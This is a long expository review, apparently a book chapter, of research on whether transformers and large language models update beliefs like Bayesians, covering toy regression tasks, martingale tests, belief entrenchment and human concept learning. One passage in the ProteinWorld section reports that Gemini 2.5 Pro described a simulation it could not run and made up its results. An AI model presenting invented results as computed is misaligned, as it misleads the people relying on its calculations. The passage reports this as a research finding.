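In most of these experiments, the test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) also tested a transformer on tasks from a different distribution. Each task was a list of eight hidden numbers. An example consisted of eight random inputs and one output, which was the sum of each input times its corresponding hidden number, plus noise with a variance of 0.25. The transformer read a sequence of 16 examples and had to predict each output from its inputs and the examples before it. The researchers drew M tasks from a Gaussian distribution, trained the transformer on those alone, and tested it on the same M tasks and on new ones from the Gaussian.

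A Bayesian whose prior gives equal probability to the M training tasks, and none to anything else, estimates w as a weighted average of them:

estimate of w = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + v_M w_M, with vᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

Eᵢ is the total squared error that task i would make on the examples so far, and the weights v add up to one. No other estimator has a lower training loss. A Bayesian whose prior is the whole Gaussian uses ridge regression instead:

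estimate of w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X contains the inputs seen so far, y contains the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. This formula gives the w that minimises the total squared error plus σ² times the sum of the squared entries of w, so the prior works like weight decay.

The difference is easy to see with one hidden number instead of eight. Suppose the training tasks are 1 and −1, and a new task has a true value of 2. The first example has an input of 1 and an output of exactly 2. The finite-list estimate is almost exactly 1, because 1 gets about nine million times as much weight as −1. Ridge regression gives 2/1.25, or 1.6. As more examples arrive, ridge regression approaches 2, while the finite-list estimate stays at 1.

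With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the finite-list estimator, doing very well on the tasks it had trained on and badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks increased, its predictions moved gradually towards ridge regression, and it began to do much better on new tasks than the finite-list estimator. Training on more examples of each task brought the transformer closer to the finite-list estimator below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, but closer to ridge regression above it, even though the finite-list estimator would have had a lower training loss.

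Raventós and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the transformer couldn't store so many tasks precisely and worked from blurred versions of them. They replaced each task in the finite-list prior with a small Gaussian cloud, with the width that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still outperformed this blurred estimator. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold and enlarging a small transformer raised it, so regularisation and capacity both seem to matter. The threshold also roughly doubled each time the number of hidden numbers per task doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32. This growth is slow compared with that of the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities, which increases exponentially.

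Raventós and colleagues call the network above the threshold non-Bayesian because its predictions don't match the posterior predictive for its actual training tasks, though they closely match the one for the Gaussian prior. An exact Bayesian learner needs only some fixed prior, so we could also call the network close to Bayesian with either few or very many training tasks, with a different effective prior in each case. The worry that a prior was chosen to fit the results is weaker here, because the researchers had used this Gaussian to generate the tasks before training began.

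Whichever label we prefer, the result shows a limit of the argument from lowest loss. According to that argument, the transformer should learn the finite-list estimator however many training tasks there are, but here it didn't. It could solve new tasks because it didn't reach the lowest possible loss on the training tasks.

### Why networks switch strategy

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch by treating training as Bayesian inference about which strategy to use. They trained transformers on regression, a classification task, and predicting the colours of balls drawn from urns. In all three, the networks' forecasts moved between those of two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor has a prior over only the training tasks, like the finite-list estimator, and the generalising predictor has a prior over the whole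 distribution those tasks came from. With a moderate number of training tasks, the networks started out closer to the generalising predictor and later moved to the memorising one.

Their model of a network's forecast is a weighted average of the two predictors. The log odds in favour of memorising are

log odds = γ × N^(1−α) × (loss advantage) − (complexity penalty)

N is the amount of training, and the loss advantage is how much better the memorising predictor does on the training tasks. The penalty reflects the extra length of a program that must contain every training task, much as Solomonoff's prior penalises long programs. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated program length by compressing the code and data for each predictor. They fitted α, γ and a third number that sets the penalty's strength.

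Suppose α is 1/2, the penalty is 20, and the loss term has reached 10 after 10,000 training steps. The log odds of the memorising predictor are 10 − 20 = −10, so the generalising predictor dominates. After 40,000 steps the loss term is 20, so the two predictors have equal weight. After 90,000 steps it is 30, and the memorising predictor dominates. Adding tasks increases the penalty, which delays the switch to memorising.

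With those three numbers fitted to some training conditions, the model also predicted the transformers' forecasts in the others. In regression it explained 97% of the variance on average. It correctly predicted that doubling the number of tasks would more than double the time before the switch. Wider networks memorised more, which the model represents as a smaller penalty for complexity.

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute part of Raventós and colleagues' account. In the urn task, networks trained on many tasks kept drifting slowly towards memorising, so the threshold may only be the number of tasks above which the switch to memorising takes too long to observe. Raventós and colleagues had trained a small transformer for four times as long without seeing the threshold move, but they could have missed a slow enough drift.

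The model's success is good evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. It is weaker evidence that training follows Bayes' rule, because gradient descent never compares the two predictors and the formula departs from exact Bayesian inference. An exact Bayesian's log odds would grow in proportion to the data, but in the formula each further example adds less than the one before. The weights on the two predictors also depend only on training, while a full Bayesian would revise them while reading a prompt, for instance if the examples clearly came from an unfamiliar urn. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude only that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, given a bias towards simplicity and the diminishing effect of further examples.

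### Bayesian wind tunnels

Agarwal and colleagues use the name "Bayesian wind tunnels" for tasks with a known posterior and too many possibilities for a network to memorise. In one, each sequence uses a new secret code that pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such codes. After the network has seen 12 pairs, eight outputs remain, each with a probability of 1/8, so the Bayesian forecast has an entropy of 3 bits. They measured how far the entropy of the network's forecast was from the correct value at each step. Different forecasts can have the same entropy, so they also compared the transformers' full distributions with the Bayesian ones and found close agreement.

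They divided sequential Bayesian inference into three operations and tested each with a different task. Accumulation means combining evidence about something fixed, such as the secret code. Transport means carrying probabilities forward while the hidden state changes, which they tested with a new five-state hidden Markov model in each sequence. Binding means retrieving a stored item by its content, as when a network sees a list of paired symbols and later has to recall one symbol's partner.

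| Network | Error on codes (bits) | Error on hidden states (bits) | Recall accuracy | Operations lacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% | None |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% | Binding, in part |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% | Transport, binding |
| Plain feedforward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance | All three |

Mamba is a newer design that compresses past inputs into a running state and lets each new input control how that state changes. It tracked hidden states better than a transformer of similar size but needed 2.5 times as much training to match the transformer on recall. A transformer tuned for the hidden-state task had an error of 0.000075 bits. Its error grew smoothly with sequence length, reaching 0.029 bits on sequences 2.5 times as long as any in training. This suggests that it had learned a procedure it could repeat at each step.

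The LSTM's failure on hidden states is surprising, since Xie and colleagues' LSTMs outperformed transformers on data from hidden Markov models. But Xie and colleagues used the same five models throughout, so a network could store those models in its weights. In the wind tunnel, each sequence began with the rules of a new model, which the network had to read and then apply. Agarwal and colleagues limit their conclusions to what each design learned under their training procedure, and different starting weights or settings might narrow the gaps.

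Agarwal and colleagues say the transformers perform exact Bayesian inference. This is nearly right as a description of the forecasts, but it needs more support as a claim about mechanism, particularly for the secret codes, where a network can get the right answer by ruling out the outputs that have already appeared and spreading the probability evenly over the rest. They found that removing any one layer from the transformer increased its error more than tenfold, and that attention narrowed in later layers to the remaining possibilities. These findings fit a process of elimination, which agrees with Bayes' rule here but wouldn't be enough for most problems.

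Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, set a harder problem, in which the network also has to infer the kind of rule. In one version, half the codes for the numbers 0 to 15 were arbitrary, and the other half shifted every number by the same amount, wrapping round after 15. Suppose the first pair is 3 and 7. Either kind of code would turn 3 into 7 with probability 1/16, so this pair favours neither. If the next pair is 10 and 14, a shift of 4 makes that output certain, while an arbitrary code gives it a probability of 1/15. The probability of a shift rises from 0.5 to 0.94, and a third matching pair raises it to 0.995. By then the Bayesian forecast has an entropy of 0.056 bits, compared with 3.7 bits for someone who assumes the code is arbitrary.

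A transformer with 2.8 million weights learned to do this to within 0.12 bits. Dalal and colleagues then relabelled the numbers with arbitrary symbols, using a new labelling in each sequence and supplying a key at the start. They repeated the comparison with swapping rules, where if 3 becomes 7 then 7 becomes 3, and with three-way cycles, where 3 might become 7, 7 become 12 and 12 become 3. Neither kind of rule needs arithmetic, so those versions had no key.

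| Choice between | Error with numbers (bits) | Error with new symbols each time (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps and arbitrary codes | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Swaps and three-way cycles | 0.077 | 0.076 |
| Shifts and arbitrary codes | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiplication and arbitrary codes | 0.03 | 1.17 |

When the symbols' meanings changed, the network could detect rules based on matching but not rules that required arithmetic. Making the transformer 112 times larger reduced its error on shifts only from 1.28 to 1.17 bits. When the symbols were arbitrary but kept the same meanings throughout training, the error was just 0.009 bits, so using arbitrary symbols wasn't the problem. A transformer trained only to decode the key did so perfectly. One trained to decode it and then add a number was right 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The difficulty seems to be combining the two steps.

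Even with ordinary numbers, the transformer failed to detect rules that multiply by one number and then add another. Its error was 1.11 bits, and a model nine times larger did no better. Dalal and colleagues didn't try the gradual curriculum or longer training that had helped with shifts, so a better training method might still succeed.

The Bayesian forecast had the lowest loss in every task, so the failures show that a network's success depends heavily on whether gradient descent can find that forecast. The failures are also evidence against the idea that the networks had learned Bayes' rule as a general method, because a Bayesian with the key would reach the same conclusion whatever the symbols were. The networks had learned specific calculations that agree with Bayes' rule on certain kinds of problem.

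### From toy tasks to large models

The wind-tunnel experiments show that a transformer with under three million weights can produce nearly exact Bayesian forecasts. A large language model should be able to represent the same calculations, but the experiments don't establish that training on text leads it to use them. The small networks were trained on narrow families of tasks, usually with unlimited new sequences and a test drawn from the same source.

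For ordinary text, nobody can list the tasks or how often each occurs, so there is no known posterior predictive to compare with a model's predictions. Raventós and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to divide a body of text into tasks or measure their diversity. We therefore can't tell which side of the threshold a language model is on. In the small experiments, larger networks memorised more, and greater task diversity made networks generalise more. Large language models have both more weights and more varied data, and the experiments don't show which effect is stronger at that scale.

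Commercial language models also undergo further training that rewards behaviour other than accurate prediction, such as giving helpful answers, and the argument from lowest loss doesn't cover that training. Dalal and colleagues gave their swapping task to several commercial models. The models' forecasts moved in the right direction but were far less accurate than those of the small transformer, which was trained only on that task.

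## Tests of belief updating in large language models

Some requirements apply to a Bayesian with any prior. Researchers can test a large language model against these requirements by comparing its forecasts with one another, even when the posterior predictive distribution is unknown.

### The martingale test

Bayesians can't expect to change their minds in a particular direction. After three heads and a tail, the Bayesian with a uniform prior over the coin's bias gives heads a probability of 2/3. Another head would raise this forecast to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. The average of the two, weighted by the present forecast, is

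2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3

A Bayesian's expected next forecast equals the present one. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. If the present forecast were below 0.7 but the expected next forecast were 0.7, the Bayesian would have a reason to raise the forecast before seeing the next flip.

Some error-correcting rules fail this test. Suppose a learner moves its forecast a fifth of the way towards 1 after a head but only a tenth of the way towards 0 after a tail. From 0.5, the forecast moves to 0.6 or 0.45, which average 0.525, so it tends to rise even when the coin behaves as predicted.

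The delta rule with a constant step passes the martingale test. After heads, heads, tails, heads, its forecast for heads was 0.635. Another head will raise the forecast to 0.708, and a tail will lower it to 0.508. Weighted by their forecast probabilities, 0.635 and 0.365, these average 0.635. The average equals the current forecast at every step because the rule moves in proportion to its error, and the expected error under its own forecast is zero. Yet its forecasts depend on the order of the flips, so it can't be an exact Bayesian learner of a fixed coin. Passing the test is necessary for such a learner but not sufficient.

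De Finetti proved that a system whose forecasts are exchangeable, for sequences of any length, must forecast like a Bayesian with some prior over the coin's bias. Forecasts are exchangeable if they imply the same probability for a sequence whatever order its items come in. The constant-step rule fails this condition because, starting from 0.5, it gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 0.096 and tails-heads-heads 0.104, while the Bayesian gives each 1/12.

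The martingale test is practical because a model can generate the data for it. Suppose a 100-patient drug trial has results for the first 50 patients and a model generates the rest. Its average forecast for patient 51 shouldn't depend on whether it first generates results for patients 52 to 100, because generated results contain no new information.

### Results from 2024

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes ran this test on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model a series of observations and had it continue the series many times. The observations were flips of a coin that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, numbers drawn from a bell curve, or short descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease.

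The researchers calculated three statistics from the continuations. The first measured whether the average value drifted between the start of a continuation and later points, and the second measured whether an earlier value predicted later changes. They compared both with the range that a Bayesian model produced under the same procedure. The third was the spread of the estimates of the coin's bias across continuations, which shows how uncertain the language model is about that bias. If the language model is Bayesian, four times as many flips should roughly halve this spread.

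With 50 flips in the prompt and continuations of 25, most models stayed within the Bayesian range, though GPT-4 often did not. With continuations of 100 flips, models left the range more often. On the bell-curve data, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main comparison, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian forecasts under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the patient descriptions. As flips accumulated, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would, while the larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

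A poor choice of prior for the comparison can't easily explain these failures. In one coin experiment, replacing the uniform prior with one that strongly favoured tails changed the Bayesian range by only about 0.0001. Long continuations are a harsh test, though, because a model with a 1% chance of lapsing at each step has a 63% chance of lapsing at least once in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues allowed for this by keeping the continuations fairly short and removing outliers.

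"Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian? A Martingale Perspective" (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) concluded that its experiments had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian. That seems right if "Bayesian" means exactly Bayesian, at least for the models of 2024.

### The cost of depending on order

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models don't exactly match Bayesian inference and measure the extra log loss that results. Suppose the Bayesian forecast of heads is 0.5, and a model forecasts 0.4 when it reads the earlier flips in one order and 0.6 when it reads them in another. The average of its forecasts matches the Bayesian forecast, but with either order alone it loses an extra 0.029 bits per flip. They prove that the expected extra loss for a random order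 equals the extra loss of the averaged forecast plus the loss added by using only one order.

They tested two sizes of Qwen2.5, an openly available model from 2024. With 256 flips in the prompt, in a single order, the loss per forecast was 0.020 bits higher than the Bayesian's for the 7-billion-weight version and 0.011 bits higher for the 14-billion-weight version. Averaging over orders reduced these gaps to about 0.002 and 0.001 bits. The scores include a small adjustment that keeps any forecast from reaching zero.

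Small losses after 256 flips are weak evidence for a Bayesian account, since a forecaster who used the observed frequency of heads would do almost as well. The difference matters when there are few flips, because after one head the observed frequency implies that tails is impossible. With four flips in the prompt, Qwen's averaged forecasts were closer to the Bayesian's than to the observed frequency, by more than a tenth of a bit. They were about as close to Laplace's formula, but that formula is also Bayesian.

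Chlon and colleagues could also read the counts of flips from the model's internal activity almost perfectly. They then copied the relevant part of this activity from one prompt into another, which restored 85% to 88% of the difference between the two forecasts. Copying random parts had almost no effect. This shows that the model uses the counts to make its forecasts. But a learner that calculates frequencies also needs counts, so the experiment doesn't single out Bayes' rule.

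Much of the dependence on order was traced to the signals that tell a transformer where each item stands in its input. Giving every example the same position signals reduced the variation between orders 21-fold but made this model's forecasts slightly worse.

Sensitivity to the order of examples harms forecasts more on some tasks than on others. On a standard test of general knowledge, averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples hardly improved Qwen's forecasts. When the model had to answer questions from a collection of evidence, averaging over orders helped about 45 times as much. Real data may also cause other problems. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) asked language models to imitate simple linear models when making predictions from mostly medical data, then worked out the prior and posterior that the predictions implied. The posteriors matched Bayesian inference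 on some datasets but not others.

### Drift without new evidence

Reasoning at length about a question shouldn't move a probability in a direction that was predictable at the start. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested this on six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4. The questions asked for forecasts of events, opinions on contested issues, or decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model read the reasoning and rated the probability expressed at each stage. The researchers then fitted a straight line:

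change in probability = M × (starting probability) + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If M is 0.1, an estimate that starts at 0.8 moves, on average, 0.06 further upwards than one that starts at 0.2. A positive score means reasoning tends to reinforce the initial leaning, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had a positive score. The average was 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Instructions to think critically barely reduced the overall average. Having two copies of a model debate worked better for forecasts, where 12 of 18 scores were negative and none differed reliably from zero. Higher scores were associated with less accurate forecasts, but not with less accurate decisions about papers.

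Random errors in rating the starting probabilities would tend to lower the score, so they don't readily explain so many positive results. But the score can't distinguish a stubborn reasoner from one who started out too cautiously, because Bayesians are only guaranteed a score of zero if their starting probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. Someone whose starting probabilities were all too close to 0.5 would tend to move towards 0 or 1 as they learned more, and would get a positive score even if they updated correctly.

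In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the ambiguity about what the model's probabilities are by reading the probability of each option directly from the output. They had small open models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one sequence. A model's own answers add no information about the question, so its average forecast should not change. Llama 3.1 8B's average forecast drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently generated answers in the prompt removed most of the drift, as did further training that made early forecasts resemble later ones.

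The settled forecasts can still be poor. On a test of common sense, including the five answers in the prompt raised accuracy from 50% to 78%, which was no better than asking the question once in the ordinary way. It also widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 13 to 20 percentage points. A forecast that never changed would pass the martingale test perfectly, so stability alone is a poor sign of learning from evidence.

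### Updating over long games

Games give players evidence about a hidden fact. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play a version of poker, repeated two-choice games against an opponent of unknown type, and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one person who doesn't know a secret word. They asked the models for probabilities and trained simple linear formulas, called probes, to read the hidden fact from the models' internal activity.

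Sobotka and colleagues scored the belief updates with a measure from *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025). Suppose one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and the other 40%. Seeing A should double the odds in favour of the first type, whatever they were before. The measure is the correlation, over many such cases, between the change in log odds that Bayes' rule requires and the model's actual change. A model that always changed its log odds by half the required amount would still have a perfect correlation, so they also measured the size of the changes.

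In the early rounds, the probabilities read from internal activity followed Bayes' rule much better than the ones the models stated. The correlation with Bayes' rule then fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the two-choice games and by turn 3 of the other two. In the two-choice games, Llama's internal updates began at about the right size but became too small. The opponent's first and latest moves were easier to read from Llama's activity than those in between, although the order of moves doesn't matter when the opponent's strategy is fixed.

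This is a more serious departure than the few hundredths of a bit in the coin experiments, and it occurred in games of at most a few dozen moves. But when choosing a move, the models were instructed to reply with the move alone, so the main results are about processing without written reasoning.

### Explicit reasoning and code

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared the same models with and without such reasoning. They first checked whether the models' stated probabilities obeyed the laws of probability, since any that didn't would allow a Dutch book. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. It also gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 at some point in 2026 and a 90% chance that it would close below $140, which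 cannot be justified because any price below $140 is also below $150.

When the questions came in separate conversations, more than half the sets of answers broke the law being tested for almost every combination of model and law. When the questions came one after another in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The high rates partly reflect noise, because the study counted even tiny discrepancies and the answers had some randomness. The low rates are also ambiguous, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 50% needs only to subtract it from 100% to give a consistent answer.

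One of the two tasks in the main experiments was 20 Questions, in which a model asked yes-or-no questions to identify one of 40 animals. Nobody can specify the correct probabilities for every animal and question, so Filbry and colleagues built the Bayesian comparison from the model's own judgements of the answer to each question for each animal. They tested whether the model combined those judgements consistently.

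The other task, ProteinWorld, had a correct answer that didn't depend on the model. Each invented world had eight types of protein, eight hidden attributes and six possible experiments, and the prompt contained the prior and every formula needed to compute the likelihoods. A few lines of algebra give the posterior in the simple version, but the hard version requires numerical approximation.

They measured how far each model's posterior was from the Bayesian posterior as the extra log loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the Bayesian ones. This measure heavily penalises a model for ruling out a hypothesis that is still possible. They also let a Bayesian program choose its own experiments from the start, to find out how much the models' errors worsened their later decisions.

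Without reasoning, all five models tested moved far from the Bayesian posterior after a few experiments, in both tasks. By the end, they gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the Bayesian program did. In a small example from ProteinWorld, a single measurement should have left one protein with a probability of 96.7% and another with 3.3%. Gemma 4 31B gave them 64.3% and 35.7%. This was typical of the newer models, which identified the most probable answer but misjudged the probabilities.

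With reasoning switched on, the same model got this example exactly right. It wrote out the prior, calculated the likelihood of the measurement for each protein, multiplied the two and rescaled the results. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, the three models with a reasoning mode came close to the Bayesian posterior however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B chose experiments as well as the Bayesian program did. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic slips or cases where the model ran out of space. In 20 Questions, reasoning helped all three models, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

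Reasoning alone wasn't enough for the hard version. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's posteriors in one example with four proteins.

| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
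| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

Gemini correctly identified the problem as one with no exact formula that called for simulating many random cases. Unable to run a simulation, it described one and made up the results, and its posterior was about 1.5 bits from the correct one. When told not to simulate, it reasoned from typical values and wrongly ruled out two proteins, which put its posterior about seven bits away. When it could run code, it wrote a correct program with a million random samples and came very close to the right answer. Across the full set of hard problems, running code made its posteriors and its choice of experiments as good as the Bayesian program's.

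Engineers had dealt with language models' poor updating by keeping the probabilities in an outside program and asking the model only narrow questions. Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning models did about as well in 20 Questions when they managed the whole process themselves. The failures of 2024 are therefore a poor guide to what models can do when they have time to calculate, although such failures may still be typical of quick answers.

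### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Linlu Qiu and colleagues tried to improve the quick answers themselves, with a method called Bayesian teaching. In each of the five rounds of their main task, the model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then learned which one the user preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user had a fixed, hidden preference about each feature. A Bayesian program could calculate the probability of every combination of preferences after each round. The researchers trained one copy of a language model to reproduce the program's recommendations, including its mistakes, and another to reproduce the user's actual choices.

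Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, including Qiu, retested the models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026). The copy of Gemma 2 9B trained on the Bayesian's recommendations agreed with the Bayesian 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on correct answers. The original model was near the chance level of 33%. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained copy.

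Imitating a fallible teacher works better than learning from the right answers. A likely reason is that the user's choice in an early round often depends on preferences that the evidence hasn't yet revealed, so the right answer is partly random given what the model has seen. The Bayesian teacher's recommendation is always a sensible response to the evidence so far. By the argument from lowest loss, unlimited training on the correct answers should lead to much the same recommendations, so the teacher's advantage is probably that the model needs less training.

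Tsvilodub and colleagues also used probes to read approximate probabilities for the user's preferences from the internal activity of both trained copies, more accurately from the Bayesian-trained one. They then altered this activity to represent a different preference and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The Bayesian-trained copy responded correctly 77% of the time and the other copy 52%, where chance is 50%. The other copy therefore seems to contain information about the user that it hardly uses.

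In another test, the researchers fed the probabilities read from each model into the Bayesian program's formula for choosing a flight. This raised the Bayesian-trained copy's agreement with the program only from 84% to 86%, but raised the other copy's from 69% to 78%. Bayesian teaching thus seems to have improved both the model's internal estimates and how it uses them. The Bayesian-trained copy's remaining errors come mainly from its estimates, or from the difficulty of reading them.

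There is limited evidence that the skill transfers. According to *Adaptive Domain Models* (2026), Qiu and colleagues saw better updating in recommendation and shopping tasks. These tasks all involve inferring people's preferences from their choices, and Tsvilodub and colleagues say that other kinds of problem still need testing. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) applies a similar method to guessing words, decoding circuits and recommending films. One version trains the model to write out its probabilities before acting on them.

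### Calculated posteriors and stated beliefs

When Gemma 4 works through a ProteinWorld problem, it writes out the priors and likelihoods in its reasoning and combines them by Bayes' rule. For that problem, it is Bayesian in even the strongest sense of the term. Its answer gets worse when the reasoning is switched off, so the written steps contribute to the answer.

This is still better evidence of a learned skill than of a mind that works by Bayesian inference. A student who can solve the same problem on paper may recognise faces or understand speech in a different way. The prompt supplied the hypotheses, the prior and the formulas, and asked for a posterior. If Bayesian inference were the model's general way of handling evidence, its quick answers to the same problem should have been nearly right as well. The results from 20 Questions are more suggestive, because nobody supplied the likelihoods.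 But the prompts included instructions to check each animal against all the earlier answers, which is much of what the task requires.

The flight-recommending model is an intermediate case. It updates without writing anything down, but it learned to do so from thousands of examples of a Bayesian's behaviour. It shows that gradient descent can produce something close to Bayesian updating in one kind of task. It doesn't show that ordinary training on text does so, and the original model's near-chance performance suggests that such training didn't for this task.

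Most of these tests also assume that a model has a belief to measure, and it's unclear which measurement would reveal it. Filbry and colleagues found that a model's answer can depend on how the question is worded or which conversation it comes in. Capstick and colleagues found that the priors models stated when asked directly were more informative than the priors implied by their predictions on the same problems. In four of five tests by Sobotka and colleagues, the probabilities that probes read from models' internal activity were more accurate than the probabilities the models stated. That comparison favours the probes somewhat, because the researchers had trained them on the correct answers.

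A traditional way to measure belief is to look at choices, as the betting arguments do. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that in about 95% of the two-choice games, a model would have earned more by playing the best response to the probabilities read from its internal activity. When they wrote those probabilities into the prompt, play changed considerably but didn't reliably improve. So choices, statements and internal activity can imply three different probabilities for the same fact, and a model might look Bayesian by one measure but not by the others.

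It seems reasonable to call a probability a belief to the extent that it stays stable when the question is reworded, responds to evidence and guides what the model does. By that standard, the Bayesian-trained model has something like beliefs about its user's flight preferences. Even in that model, Tsvilodub and colleagues could read the probabilities in the network's upper layers, where altering them no longer affected the recommendation.

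## Experiments on human judgement and learning

People's beliefs are about as hard to measure as a language model's, because psychologists have to infer them from what people say and choose. The best evidence that human learning is Bayesian comes from tasks in which people learn a concept from very few examples. Neural networks have traditionally done badly at such tasks unless they were trained extensively first.

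### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (2000), Tenenbaum told eight people about a computer program that accepts only some of the whole numbers up to 100. He showed them one or four numbers that the program accepted, and asked how likely it was to accept each of 30 others. After seeing only 60, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 50 slightly higher than 51. After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, they rated multiples of 10 close to 1 and everything else close to 0, even though a program that accepted all even numbers, or all multiples of 5, could have produced the same four examples.

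Tenenbaum's model explains the change through the likelihood. If the examples are drawn at random from the numbers the program accepts, each has a probability of one over the size of that set. There are ten multiples of 10 up to 100, so under the hypothesis "multiples of 10" the four examples have a likelihood of (1/10)⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Under "all numbers to 100" it is (1/100)⁴, or 1 in 100 million. The four examples therefore favour "multiples of 10" by 10,000 to 1, whereas 60 alone favours it by only 10 to 1.

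With just four hypotheses and equal priors, the posteriors are:

| Hypothesis | Numbers accepted | After 60 | After 60, 80, 10, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 10 | 10 | 0.556 | 0.940 |
| Multiples of 5 | 20 | 0.278 | 0.059 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.111 | 0.0015 |
| All numbers to 100 | 100 | 0.056 | 0.0001 |

The probability that the program accepts 55 is the sum of the probabilities of the two hypotheses that include it, "multiples of 5" and "all numbers". It falls from 0.33 after one example to 0.06 after four.

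The full model had 5,083 hypotheses, which were mathematical rules and every interval of consecutive numbers. The intervals explain what people did after seeing 60, 52, 57 and 55. No simple rule fits those numbers, but many intervals of similar size do, and averaging over them gives ratings that fall gradually with distance from the examples, as people's did. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings. Tenenbaum also tested versions with one Bayesian ingredient removed. A version that ignored the size of each hypothesis accounted for 74%, and one that used only the smallest hypothesis, without averaging, accounted for 47%.

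He found a similar pattern when people learned invented words from photographs. After seeing one Dalmatian called a "blicket", they were unsure how broadly the word applied, but after seeing three, they were convinced that it meant Dalmatians.

The likelihood in the number game is well justified, because the instructions described the examples as random. The prior is less so, since Tenenbaum based the hypotheses on earlier studies of which digits people find similar and left adjustable both the balance between rules and intervals and the typical size of an interval.

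### Assumptions chosen after the fact

Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), argue that Bayesian theories are almost impossible to refute. When a prediction fails, a modeller can change the prior, the likelihood or the goal people are assumed to have, and still describe the behaviour as close to optimal.

In one puzzle, people see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, and decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. Only the A and the 7 could break the rule, but people often turn over the 2 and rarely the 7. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that this is nearly optimal if people want to know whether the letter and the number are related at all, and assume that As and 2s are both rare. But when other researchers reviewed 65 experiments on a related task, in which people judge whether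 a conclusion follows from an "if" statement, the model fitted the results only if the events in both parts of the statement were assumed to be fairly common. Oaksford and Chater replied that people treat the "if" statement as a conjecture in the card task and as an assertion in the other. That may be right, but it is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the Bayesian part of the theory.

The choice of what people are assumed to be aiming for can be just as flexible. Goalkeepers save more penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they nearly always jump early. In one analysis, jumping early counted as optimal on the grounds that goalkeepers feel worse if they concede a goal while standing still. If goalkeepers had waited, waiting could have counted as optimal in the same kind of analysis, on the assumption that they aim to save penalties.

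Bowers and Davis also complain that modellers rarely compare Bayesian models with serious alternatives. In 2006 Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a cake will take to bake if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers closely matched Bayesian predictions with priors taken from real-world data. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei then matched these answers equally well with a simple heuristic in which each person relies on about two remembered cases. The Bayesian model did better than this heuristic in later experiments, but Bowers and Davis consider the heuristic too weak an alternative. They suggest that, for questions about lifespans, people might just know that men live to about 75 and add a few years for anyone already older than that.

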